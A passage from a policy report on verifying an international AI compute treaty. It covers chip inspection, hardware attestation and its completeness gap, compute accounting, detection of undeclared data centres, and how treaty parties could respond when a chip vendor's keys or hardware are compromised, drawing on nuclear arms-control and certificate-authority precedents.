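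*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that a microscope can reveal the dopants, which Becker and colleagues had assumed it could not. The researchers took a chip that used the same principle to prevent copying and stripped it down to the layer where the wiring touches the transistors. Differently doped regions collect charge differently under the electron beam, so they appear lighter or darker, and the researchers could distinguish all four combinations of dopants. However, this layer can require up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

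The disagreement is now mostly about cost. According to the 2015 paper on self-tests, such imaging works in theory but is extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues left dopants out of their study because they expect good images of a whole chip to be expensive and hard to obtain. Two states could probably afford such imaging for a small chip of an older generation. The published experiments give no reason to think that anyone can do it yet for an AI accelerator.

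### Thirty years of electronics for warheads

The same problem arose in nuclear arms control, with far simpler machines. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Researchers therefore built information barriers, devices that measure the radiation but show only a green or red light. The host fears that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light. A host who controls everything "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", as Alexander Glaser of Princeton University said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

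Britain and Norway tried to solve this by building an information barrier together, in a project that began in 2007. In 2009 they rehearsed an inspection with their roles reversed, so Norway played the state with nuclear weapons. A cobalt source stood in for the warhead. Both sides understood the design because they had worked on it together, but no treaty has adopted the device.

A later prototype, the IBX, compares an object's gamma radiation with a template recorded from a trusted warhead. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes it as a cheap platform for researchers to compare ideas, not as equipment for real inspections. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system. Engineers could build working devices but could not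 show that the devices contained no hidden switches.

Arms control treaties have worked without proof that inspection equipment contained no hidden functions. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They checked the counters with a test source and did little or nothing to examine the software for tampering.

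Kütt and Glaser proposed using the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple II, and built a prototype around it. When these chips were made, nobody expected them to be used in warhead inspections, so nobody had a reason to hide a switch in them for that purpose. The 6502 is also easy to examine because it has only about 3,500 transistors, and its 8-micron features are nearly 300 times as wide as those of 28 nm chips. A state might try to pass off new, altered chips as old ones, but both sides could check every transistor.

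No vintage AI accelerators exist, and intelligence agencies had reasons to tamper with processors long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. An old processor could still serve as the small trusted computer that compares outputs in Cankaya's replay room. A 6502 at 1 megahertz can compare roughly 60,000 bytes a second, so it could check a 1,000-token answer in well under a second, but it would be far too slow to hash the traffic on a data-centre link.

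Other researchers tried to avoid electronics altogether. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a method that scrambles the measurement physically, so protecting the warhead's secrets does not depend on a circuit or program. Cankaya uses glass splitters for similar reasons.

### Choosing chips at random for destruction

Examining a chip this closely destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. The supplier delivers more chips than the site needs, and the inspectors then choose some at random so that the supplier can't keep altered chips out of the sample. Each side takes its share of the sample to its own laboratory and compares the chips with the agreed layout. The remaining chips are kept under seal until installation. The parties should do this before the chips hold any secrets, because otherwise the host would hand over those secrets with the sample.

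The arithmetic favours the inspectors when a supplier has altered many chips. It is much less kind when one altered chip is enough. Suppose the replay room needs 20 small processors, the supplier delivers 40, and the inspectors destroy half. If a single chip is bad, the chance that they pick it is

$$\frac{20}{40} = 50\%.$$

To reach 95% they would have to order 400 chips and destroy 380. For a cheap security chip, this might be acceptable.

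AI accelerators are harder to check. A sample of 300 H100s would cost $9 million at about $30,000 each, which is only 3% of the price of the declared data centre's 10,000 GPUs. But photographing a single layer of all 300 would take one microscope about 31 years.

Inspecting more chips doesn't help if the laboratory can't tell an altered cell from an unaltered one, because the two will look identical on every chip.

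Even a reliable laboratory learns only about the features that all the chips share. The remaining chips could have different firmware or keys that someone has copied, and someone could replace them on the way to the site. Inspectors can learn a little more by recording how much power each sampled chip uses during a set of tests before they destroy it, then running the same tests on the remaining chips. Dorschel and colleagues recommend such measurements because they are cheap, but point out that they may miss a Trojan with a rare trigger.

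### Whether a chip can make its own secret

Images of a chip cannot show who else knows its secret key, so the origin of the key needs a different solution. One candidate is the physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret. In one common kind, each cell of a small memory settles at 0 or 1 when the chip powers on, usually at the same value each time. The chip corrects the few cells that change and hashes the resulting pattern into a key.

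With a physical unclonable function (PUF), the factory has no key to write into fuses, and Petrie and Aarne note that scanning equipment cannot passively read the secret. They also suggest building a PUF into the enclosure around a chip. Opening the enclosure would change the PUF's measurements, so the chip could no longer produce its signing key.

The vendor could still learn the secret by reading it out in the factory. A dishonest designer could also replace the PUF with a circuit that computes a random-looking pattern from the serial number and a secret formula, and the two would behave alike from the outside. Despite its name, a "physically unclonable function" has also been cloned. In 2013, researchers in Berlin read the start-up pattern of one chip and reproduced it in another, using specialised laboratory equipment that a state would have.

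The treaty parties could instead create a new key after the chip arrives, in a way that lets each of them check its own contribution. The chip picks a secret number $c$ and publishes $C = cG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying by $G$ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to undo it. The prover and the verifier then each send the chip a secret number, $a$ and $b$, over separate private connections, and publish $A = aG$ and $B = bG$. The chip's signing key and public key become

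$$d = c + a + b, \qquad Q = C + A + B.$$

Anyone can check the second sum, so the chip can't ignore a contribution. Even if the vendor knows $c$ and tells the prover, they can't compute $d$ because they don't have $b$. True2F, a login token that researchers at Stanford and Google described in 2019, creates its keys in a similar way.

The vendor would have no part in creating a key like this, and inspectors could record $Q$ in their own register without the vendor's certificate. This method would require chips designed for the purpose, since the attestation keys of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all depend on secrets from the factory. The chip would also hold the finished key, and a hidden function could leak it through the chip's signatures, so the parties would still have to examine the silicon.

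## What attestation leaves out: undeclared machines and workloads

Attestations cover only the machines and programs that the prover presents to the verifier. This limit would remain even if inspectors could show that a chip had no hidden functions and that nobody else had a copy of its key, so that every attestation it signed was true.

The completeness gap is the difference between the computing that a set of attestations covers and all the computing that took place. Let $T$ be the number of operations (mostly additions and multiplications) that all the prover's chips performed over some period, and $A$ the number that valid attestations account for. An attestation does not count operations, but the attested software can keep a log of them. The gap is

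$$U = T - A.$$

Attestations show that $T$ is at least $A$. They put no upper limit on $T$, because a chip doing unreported work adds to $T$ without changing anything in the reports. If known machines could have done at most $K$ operations and hidden machines at most $H$, then

$$U \le (K - A) + H.$$

So the verifier has to reconcile the accounts of the known machines, which reduces $K - A$, and look for hidden machines, which reduces $H$. Both tasks need evidence from outside the attestations, even if measurement coverage is complete.

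Adding more signers does not reveal undeclared machines or workloads. Suppose ten companies attest all their declared servers every hour, using chips from several vendors, and every statement is true. One company may still have left 13 servers off its list. Another may run approved software at each check and something else in between. An eleventh company may never have joined. The verifier can conclude that all machines complied only if it knows its list is complete, and attestations from the machines on the list cannot establish that.

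Chips that both sides helped to design have the same limit. Petrie and colleagues expect their flexHEG devices to support the claim that nobody ever trained a model above a certain size on "a particular set" of them. That claim would still be true if someone had trained a larger model on other chips.

### Four ways to leave computing out

The table assumes a perfect root of trust, meaning that nobody can forge a report or steal a key.

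| What the prover does | What the verifier receives | What the perfect root changes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an undeclared site | True reports from the declared site | Nothing |
| Leaves a chip in a declared cluster unattested | True reports from the other chips | Nothing, unless the verifier already knows the chip is there |
| Starts a second virtual machine beside the attested one | A true report about the attested one | Nothing |
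| Presents one machine's report for another | A true report from the wrong machine | The chip identifier in the report is reliable, so a register can expose the switch |

Gloria Z calls a second virtual machine on the same server a "gaping hole". The attested software can't report on that machine, because the isolation that keeps users' data private also stops it from seeing into other machines. NVIDIA's supported set-ups assign all of a server's GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but the prover could ignore that condition. It could also pause the attested machine and give the GPUs to another. The vendors' guarantees don't rule this out, because they cover the protection of a virtual machine's data and not whether the machine keeps running.

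The prover can forward the verifier's nonce from server 1 to server 2, which is running the approved software, and pass off server 2's reply as server 1's. The report is genuine and fresh. If the verifier expects 1,250 different identifiers, however, the prover needs 1,250 genuine servers that can each produce the right report, and it has to do its hidden work on other machines or on the same machines at another time.

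Attestation on current chips does not prevent the prover from leaving a chip unattested or running an unlogged virtual machine on it. The self-logging chips that Baker and colleagues propose could prevent both. The vendor normally approves a chip's system software, but Baker and colleagues think the verifier might take over that role. Chips in undeclared sites would need a further restriction that current attestation also lacks, such as slowing down unless the verifier regularly renewed a licence.

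### One per cent of a data centre

Gloria Z shows how little computing a prover would have to hide. Suppose 1% of the declared data centre's 10,000 GPUs do undeclared work, and each can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Together they perform

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 10^{15} = 10^{17}$$

operations a second. One proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations. The hidden GPUs would reach that limit in

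$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}.$$

Real training doesn't keep GPUs at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the run would take 289 days. But an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the usual 16-bit ones, so a prover that could train in 8 bits at 50% of the full 8-bit speed would bring the run back to about 117 days.

The 100 GPUs would fit in 13 of the site's 1,250 servers. At $30,000 per GPU, they would cost $3 million. The prover could also get the same amount of computing by using every GPU on the site for about 14 minutes a day.

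The limit of $10^{24}$ on training compute comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead and call the number a best guess. It is slightly below what some models near the frontier had used by August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about $3 \times 10^{24}$. They expected models trained below the limit with the methods of that time to be safe, and wanted a margin because better methods get more out of the same compute. The draft also limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to $10^{23}$.

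Other thresholds are mostly higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites another proposal at $10^{24}$. It also cites the European Union's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$, and a former US executive order that required reports above $10^{26}$. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which would prohibit training only above $10^{27}$.

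The choice determines how accurate the verifier's accounts have to be. The table shows how many GPUs a prover would have to hide to reach each limit within a year, at 40% use.

| Limit in operations | GPUs needed | Share of the declared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | 8 | 0.08% |
| $10^{24}$ | 79 | 0.8% |
| $10^{25}$ | 793 | 7.9% |
| $10^{26}$ | 7,927 | 79% |
| $10^{27}$ | 79,274 | More than the whole site |

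The verifier must account for over 99% of the site's capacity to rule out a run of $10^{24}$ operations within a year, but rough estimates would be enough to rule out a run of $10^{26}$.

### A register from factory to disposal

The verifier first needs to know how many chips there are. Under the draft treaty, each party would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into declared sites. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Otherwise, a party could falsely report 100 working chips as broken.

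New chips would enter the register at the factory, and production would stop wherever nobody could track it. This is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and colleagues add that China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor.

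Chips already delivered are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those would fill the declared data centre. A register that missed only one chip in 10,000 would still leave out about 2,000, or 20 times as many as in the example.

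The draft treaty also lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations. Seven such groups would contain 112 GPUs, more than the 100 in the example. The treaty would forbid anyone to connect them, but inspectors would have to find them to enforce the ban.

A prover's hidden stock of chips should become less of a threat with age. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so if all new chips are registered, the hidden ones will gradually wear out or become outdated. Better training methods increase the threat, because they let the remaining chips achieve more.

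### Making the declared work add up

Once the verifier knows which chips are on the site, it can estimate how much computation they could have done and ask the prover to account for it. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it corresponds to the term $K - A$ in the inequality.

$K$ depends on how efficiently the prover uses its chips. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about 50% of a chip's theoretical speed. Suppose the verifier therefore requires the prover to declare work equal to 50% of the declared data centre's theoretical maximum. If the prover's engineers secretly reach 50.5%, they gain $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, which add up to $10^{24}$ operations in 231 days.

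The verifier could assume a higher efficiency to be safe. But an honest operator that manages only 45% would then be unable to account for at least a tenth of its supposed capacity, and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators become more efficient, perhaps in return for payment, since the operators would save on electricity. That would reduce false alarms, but one side would be passing technical knowledge to its rival.

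A prover can also balance its accounts by inventing work. To prevent this, the verifier has to rerun samples of the declared work, so it can't establish that the accounts are complete without also checking that they are accurate. Even true figures can mislead if servers are better at different tasks. Baker and colleagues imagine one server that can do 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B in a given time, and another that can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover says that each server did the task it is worse at, and declares 100 operations of each task. In fact, each server did the task it is better at, for a total of 400 operations rather than the declared 200. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the declared assignment of tasks to be close to the most efficient one.

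Counters inside the chips could measure some of the work directly. But Gloria Z points out that attackers have used such counters to extract secrets from TEEs, so the prover may object to sharing the readings.

### Power and network meters

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the hidden 1% would draw about 100 kilowatts. An electricity meter can easily register that, but the verifier still has to decide whether the declared work explains it. If the verifier can predict the declared work's power use only to within 5%, the margin of error is 500 kilowatts, which could run 500 GPUs. At 40% utilization, those GPUs would perform $10^{24}$ operations in 58 days.

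More meters reduce the error. A meter for the whole site also counts the power used for cooling, whereas a meter on each server would show at once that 13 servers were running when they should have been off. Server meters would be much less useful if the prover spread the hidden work evenly across servers, because each server draws about 8 kilowatts and ordinary changes in the workload could easily hide a difference of 1%, or 80 watts. Baker and colleagues also consider a sensor for every chip, but this might require changes to the server's design. Wherever the meters are placed, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and backup generators.

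Network meters can help distinguish training from inference, because training moves far more data between servers. If the prover trained a model across 13 servers, the traffic between them would be conspicuous on any link the verifier monitored. Taps that record the data itself could reveal more, but Baker and colleagues warn that taps are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the prover shares the key. The encryption that protects data in confidential computing can therefore prevent the verifier from using a tap to check whether the attestations are complete.

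Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. An agreement with a limit of $10^{26}$ fits that description better than one with a limit of $10^{24}$.

### Timed memory challenges

A hidden program usually needs memory as well as processing power. Gloria Z suggests having a GPU run a quick computation on data that should already be in its memory, such as the approved model's weights. If the GPU has to fetch the data from elsewhere, the answer arrives late. Filling the spare memory with random data and checking it in the same way would leave no room for anything else.

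The prover might clear the memory for a hidden job and restore it afterwards. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its connection to the rest of the server carries about 64 gigabytes a second, so restoring everything would take more than a second, which is far too slow if the answer is due within a few milliseconds.

Suppose the prover uses every GPU for hidden work for 14 minutes a day, and the verifier challenges one GPU somewhere on the site every hour, at an unpredictable moment. Each challenge has about a 1% chance of arriving during the hidden work. After 13 days and 312 challenges, the chance that at least one has caught the prover is

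$$1 - 0.99^{312} \approx 0.96.$$

Memory challenges work well against a prover that borrows time on registered GPUs. They cannot detect a GPU missing from the register, because the verifier never challenges it. A hidden job could also escape notice by using the approved model, for instance to write training material for another model, because it would then need little extra memory. Or the prover might keep the data that the GPU is supposed to hold on a neighbouring machine that can answer within microseconds. To notice such a short delay, the verifier would need a device close to the GPU, perhaps one for each server.

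### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Meters and memory challenges can't check a site the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how hard such a site is to find as it gets smaller. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach $10^{24}$ operations at 40% use.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time to reach the limit |
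|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 289 days |

A site with 10,000 H100s is fairly easy to recognise in satellite images if nobody has tried to hide it. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in the sample. The 100 GPUs from the example would fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and their power use would not stand out, since millions of commercial buildings draw about as much.

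These estimates rest on public research. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state would probably try to conceal the site. If it did, Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could not rule out hidden sites even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 100,000 could reach the limit in seven hours.

People may expose a hidden data centre that satellites miss, because it needs builders, suppliers, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. A project with 13 servers would need far fewer, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people AI development requires. Inspections during construction, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out at nuclear facilities, could at least prevent the prover from building a secret room into a declared data centre.

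Tracking the supply of new chips makes this search easier, because the verifier then has to find only the chips that existed when the treaty began. It can concentrate on old sales records and on large buyers who can't show where their chips are. Without reliable tracking, the verifier has to keep searching for new chips indefinitely.

### What the verifier still takes from the vendor

Most of these remedies use information that the verifier would ordinarily get from the chip vendor. A compromised vendor could therefore make undeclared machines and workloads harder to detect, as well as forge attestations.

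| Remedy | What the verifier needs to know | How a compromised vendor could help the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips the vendor made and where it sent them | Deliver chips without recording them |
| Compute accounting | The chips' top speed | Supply chips that are faster than advertised |
| Power metering | The energy each kind of work requires | Supply chips that need less power than advertised |
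| Memory challenges | Memory size and response time | Add memory that the specifications omit |
| Search for hidden sites | Who bought chips, as a source of leads | Leave a buyer out of the sales records |

The verifier can measure speed, power and memory on chips it buys itself. These measurements are useful if the prover has the same chips, but a vendor working with the prover could supply the prover with a special version. To guard against this, inspectors would have to test chips picked at random from the prover's servers. Evidence from satellites, whistleblowers and electricity meters depends much less on the vendor, although even an accurate meter reading has to be compared with an expected figure.

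The register depends most on the vendor's records. The verifier could check the vendor's totals against its suppliers' totals, since each AI chip needs a known number of memory stacks and a piece of silicon from a factory such as TSMC's, but some parts fail during production. If the suppliers delivered enough parts for a million chips and inspectors were unsure about 1% of the reported failures and finished chips, 10,000 chips could be missing without a visible discrepancy. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by counting the rejected parts and watching them being destroyed.

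A prover with a vendor's help might therefore never need a false attestation. The vendor could report 100 working GPUs as rejects and deliver them to an undeclared building. A public log of certificates can expose a certificate that belongs to no chip, but it would not reveal these GPUs, because they would have no certificates. The prover could train a model on them while every attestation from the declared data centre remained true.

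## What a treaty would do when a vendor is compromised

A treaty that relied on vendors' attestations would need a plan for when someone discovers a stolen key or a serious flaw. Published proposals for AI verification don't contain one, although Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take when its findings are ambiguous. The sequence below is therefore this report's own analysis, based on their list, the responses of companies and governments when other key systems failed, and the practice of nuclear inspectors.

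1. Somebody detects the compromise.
2. The treaty parties receive notice of it.
3. Investigators work out the scope, meaning which keys, chips and dates it affects.
4. The verifier suspends its trust in those keys.
5. Other checks take over in the meantime.
6. The vendor repairs the chips, or the parties replace them.
7. The parties review the records they had already accepted.

The order isn't rigid. If investigators need months to establish the scope, the verifier has to suspend trust long before they finish.

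The details depend on what the forger obtained. This table, also analysis, covers the six kinds of vendor compromise.

| Compromise | Who could detect it | What the verifier must reject | Can firmware repair it? | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a certificate-signing key | Anyone who compares certificates with a public log or a register of chips | The signing key and every certificate under it that a register can't confirm | No, but the vendor can certify genuine chips again with a new key | Reports signed with chip keys that inspectors recorded earlier; a second root; taps and replay |
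| Retained device secrets | An insider, or inspectors who receive a report from a server they have switched off | Every chip whose secret the vendor kept | No | A second root; taps and replay |
| Misuse of a firmware-signing key | An insider, or inspectors who examine the firmware stored on a server | All reports from chips that accept the key | Only if the chips can learn to refuse the old key | A second root; taps and replay |
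| Hidden hardware function | An insider, or a laboratory that takes chips apart | Every chip of that design | No | Chips of a different design; taps and replay |
| Extraction of one device's key | Inspectors who find a broken seal, or researchers who publish the method | That chip, or the whole product line if the method is easy to repeat | Sometimes, if new firmware gives the chip a new key that the attacker can't also take | Other chips' reports; seals and cameras; taps and replay |
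| An online service that gives false verdicts or withdraws | Any party that appraises the same reports itself | The service's verdicts, but not the chips | No need, since the parties can run their own appraisal service | The original reports, checked against stored certificates |

A firmware update rarely fixes these compromises, because most of them involve secrets or circuits that firmware can't change. The vendor can usually fix ordinary firmware bugs.

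### Who finds out first

DigiNotar, the Dutch company whose false certificate exposed Iranians' Google traffic in 2011, noticed the break-in well before the public did. According to *Black Tulip*, the investigating security firm's report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), DigiNotar detected the intruder on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It had missed the Google certificate, which somebody published on 28 August, 40 days after the detection. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

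In Estonia in 2017, by contrast, outsiders found the problem. A flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon let an attacker compute an identity card's secret key from its public key. About 800,000 Estonian cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people. An international group of researchers reported it on 30 August, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), an account by the state's Information System Authority (RIA). RIA later concluded in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that vendor notices and international warning systems had both failed.

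The Estonian newspaper Postimees reported in *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* that Austria had cancelled certificates because of the same flaw and written to Estonia about it. The Estonian authority read the letter and decided that it did not concern Estonian cards. A representative of the card manufacturer, Gemalto, also claimed to have warned Estonia in June, but officials described the information as very vague. A treaty's notices would therefore have to identify the affected chips precisely enough for recipients to find them in their registers.

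Giving notice of a flaw is harder between rivals, because the state that receives the notice may be the one most likely to exploit the flaw. Vendors normally ask researchers to stay silent while they prepare a fix. After Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack on AMD's Milan processors in January 2026, AMD asked them to wait until 24 February, and then until 12 May. During such a delay, one government might know about the flaw while the other didn't. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report new flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, so the Chinese government would probably learn of a flaw in a Chinese chip before the US government did.

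A treaty could require vendors to tell both sides about a flaw at the same moment, and the verifier could suspend the affected keys immediately. No source proposes this rule, but without it the notice would give a dishonest prover time to exploit the flaw. Estonia had time to wait 65 days before it suspended the affected ID cards. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, estimates that breaking one card's key would take about 140 years of processor time. By contrast, the declared data centre's 10,000 GPUs could finish a training run of $10^{24}$ operations in three days.

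### Working out the scope

Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had compromised all eight of the servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities. The servers' logs were mostly on the same machines, and the intruder had tampered with them. The investigators could therefore look for signs of misuse in the logs, but could not rule out misuse if they found none. They identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because they also found serial numbers that matched nothing in the company's records.

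Investigators could not tell the genuine certificates from the fraudulent ones, because the intruder may have been able to copy a genuine certificate's serial number and dates and change only the key. They could no longer rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, and industry standards required revoking every such certificate. The authority for card payments in shops was in a better position because its signing key had to be activated with a smartcard, which had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion.

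A treaty could prepare for a compromise by storing copies of the vendor's certificate log outside the company and having witnesses record every use of its most important keys. Investigators would then have evidence that a thief inside the vendor's network could not alter. This proposal is the report's own analysis, and it would work only for vendors that agreed to admit witnesses.

A false attestation could take longer to discover than DigiNotar's false Google certificate. Somebody used that certificate against users at almost 300,000 internet addresses, any of whom might have noticed, but a prover would show a false attestation only to the verifier. A compromised vendor would also be harder to replace, because websites could buy new certificates from DigiNotar's competitors, whereas an Intel processor can't get a new root of trust from AMD.

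### Who has the power to reject a key

A vendor normally decides which of its own keys to revoke. A treaty body would need its own power to reject them, because the vendor might be complicit, slow, or unconvinced that anything was wrong. AMD, for example, saw no need for action after Shen and Qin recovered Milan's root secret.

The response to DigiNotar worked because others could withdraw trust in the company without its consent. Microsoft kept its own list of trusted roots for Windows. Forstrom (2011) explained in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* that Microsoft removed two DigiNotar roots from the list on 29 August, the day after the false certificate became public. Microsoft then prepared an update to block all of the company's certificate authorities.

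Intel's procedure for restoring trust after a flaw shows that a verifier following the vendor's timetable can keep trusting vulnerable servers. Intel publishes the flaw, the fix, new certificates, and new data for judging whether a processor is up to date. The owner installs the fix, and the verifier uses the new data to check that it is installed. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists two dates for the data. For a group of TDX flaws disclosed on 10 February 2026, verifiers that asked for the "early" data could get it the same day, but those that keep the default setting will not receive it until 10 February 2027. Until then, they may continue to rate a server as up to date even though it still has the flaws.

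The year's delay gives cloud companies time to update their machines, which is sensible if the owners are honest. Under a treaty, it would give a prover a year to exploit a published flaw. Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software, described a related weakness. Intel treats several versions of the data as valid at once, and before a recent change, a verifier that relied only on Intel's root could not tell them apart. A server's owner could therefore supply an older version that made the server look better.

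A treaty body can avoid both problems with existing tools. It can fetch the early data itself, and Intel lets each verifier set its own grace period. If it issues owner endorsements, it can also revoke a chip's endorsement without waiting for the vendor, as Sakurai points out.

The appraisal service could check each report against three lists and accept it only if it passed all of them: the vendor's revocations, the treaty's register of chips, and the treaty's minimum firmware versions. No source proposes this exact design. The vendor could then reject a chip but could not force the treaty body to accept one. The treaty body could refuse a key, but it would still depend on the vendor for new certificates because it can't make the chip's existing attestation system trust a new key.

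The parties would also have to decide who can reject a key. If every party had to agree, the prover could protect its own compromised chips. If any one party could reject a key permanently, it could stop verification at its rival's sites. One middle option would be to let any party suspend a key for, say, 14 days, after which a joint commission would have to confirm the suspension.

### Suspending trust without going blind

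When a verifier suspends a root, it loses the attestations from every site that uses that vendor's chips. A state that wanted to cheat might cause a suspension on purpose, by publishing a key it had stolen or planting evidence of a theft. It could then use its data centres without attesting what they were doing, and would not have to forge a report.

How much it would gain depends on the treaty's limit. In 30 days at 40% of full speed, the declared data centre's GPUs would perform

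$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 30 \times 86{,}400 \approx 10^{25}$$

operations. That is enough for ten forbidden training runs under a limit of $10^{24}$, but only a tenth of one under a limit of $10^{26}$.

Baker and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. This would remove the prover's reason to provoke a suspension, but at $2 per GPU-hour, shutting down the declared data centre would cost $480,000 a day in lost computing.

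A rule that suspensions automatically lead to shutdowns would also tempt states to compromise a rival's vendor. If American data centres used NVIDIA's chips and Chinese ones used Huawei's, China could shut down American sites by leaking NVIDIA's key. To prevent this, the treaty could require both sides to pause the same amount of computing. It could also let inference continue while network devices blocked the heavy traffic that training needs. Both options are suggestions based on analysis, and a state whose own chips were sound would probably resent having to pause its computing.

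Smaller suspensions do less damage. The verifier can start with a single chip or firmware version, move on to a product family, and reject the root only if nothing narrower would be safe. It can also make a suspension reversible, as Estonia did. On 3 November 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, and holders of some 330,000 had updated them within about a month. The authorities would not permanently revoke the remaining certificates until 1 April 2018. Other countries had revoked theirs outright, according to RIA, and Estonia's approach made the repair easier for users.

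Anyone who depends on a compromised key will want time to replace it before it stops being trusted. Microsoft delayed its DigiNotar update in the Netherlands by a week at the Dutch government's request, so that officials could replace their certificates. The Dutch government was a victim of the attack, and nobody suspected it of having another motive. A prover could ask for the same delay and use it to cheat, so the verifier should agree only where other checks are already running.

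### What nuclear inspectors do when a seal fails

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans for equipment failures by using duplicate systems. Where nuclear material would be hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in a sealed cask, it can use two devices that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, perhaps a seal and a camera. If one fails, the other may show that nobody touched the material. If neither is conclusive, inspectors may have to measure the material again. The agency describes re-establishing a facility's inventory as "time consuming and costly", according to Baker and colleagues.

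An AI treaty could copy part of this. After a compromise, inspectors could recount the chips in the declared data centre, compare them with the register, and replace the seals. But they could not check past computing this way, because a GPU keeps no trace of what it computed last month, whereas plutonium that was in a store last month should still be there. The IAEA faced a similar difficulty after Iran removed the agency's cameras in 2022. It reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had produced and would not be able to restore that knowledge.

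The failure of a vendor's root would also have wider effects than the failure of a single seal. It would be like discovering that somebody could copy every seal of one make, at every nuclear site in the world.

The duplicate system therefore has to be running before the first one fails. For AI, it could consist of the network taps, power meters and replay room, used lightly in normal times and more heavily during a suspension. A verifier that normally reran 300 randomly chosen pieces of work a day could rerun 3,000 during a suspension, and a clean result would then limit the share of false or forbidden work to about 0.1% instead of 1%. Baker and colleagues similarly advise sampling more heavily wherever something looks suspicious.

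The prover should also keep sending attestations during the suspension. The verifier could not rely on them, but they would commit the prover to an account that other evidence might contradict.

### Repairing the chips

Estonia could repair its cards with a software update because their chips supported both main kinds of public-key cryptography, RSA and elliptic curves. The flaw affected only RSA keys, so the update could switch the cards to elliptic curves. It was released on 25 October, less than two months after the researchers' warning. Cybernetica estimates that replacing every card would have taken at least a year.

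A treaty could require similar spare methods in new chips. They would help if somebody broke one signature method, but not if a chip derived all its keys from a root secret that had leaked. The Estonian flaw also affected at least a billion chips worldwide, including identity cards in other countries and security chips in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. A treaty body that had used two of these products as independent roots could have lost both at once.

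Intel's repairs vary in how much they disrupt a data centre. The owner can replace a faulty TDX module while the server is running, if the hypervisor supports this. Other fixes need new start-up firmware and a full restart. Afterwards, the server's reports include the new version number, so the verifier can confirm the repair remotely as long as the chip's secrets are still safe.

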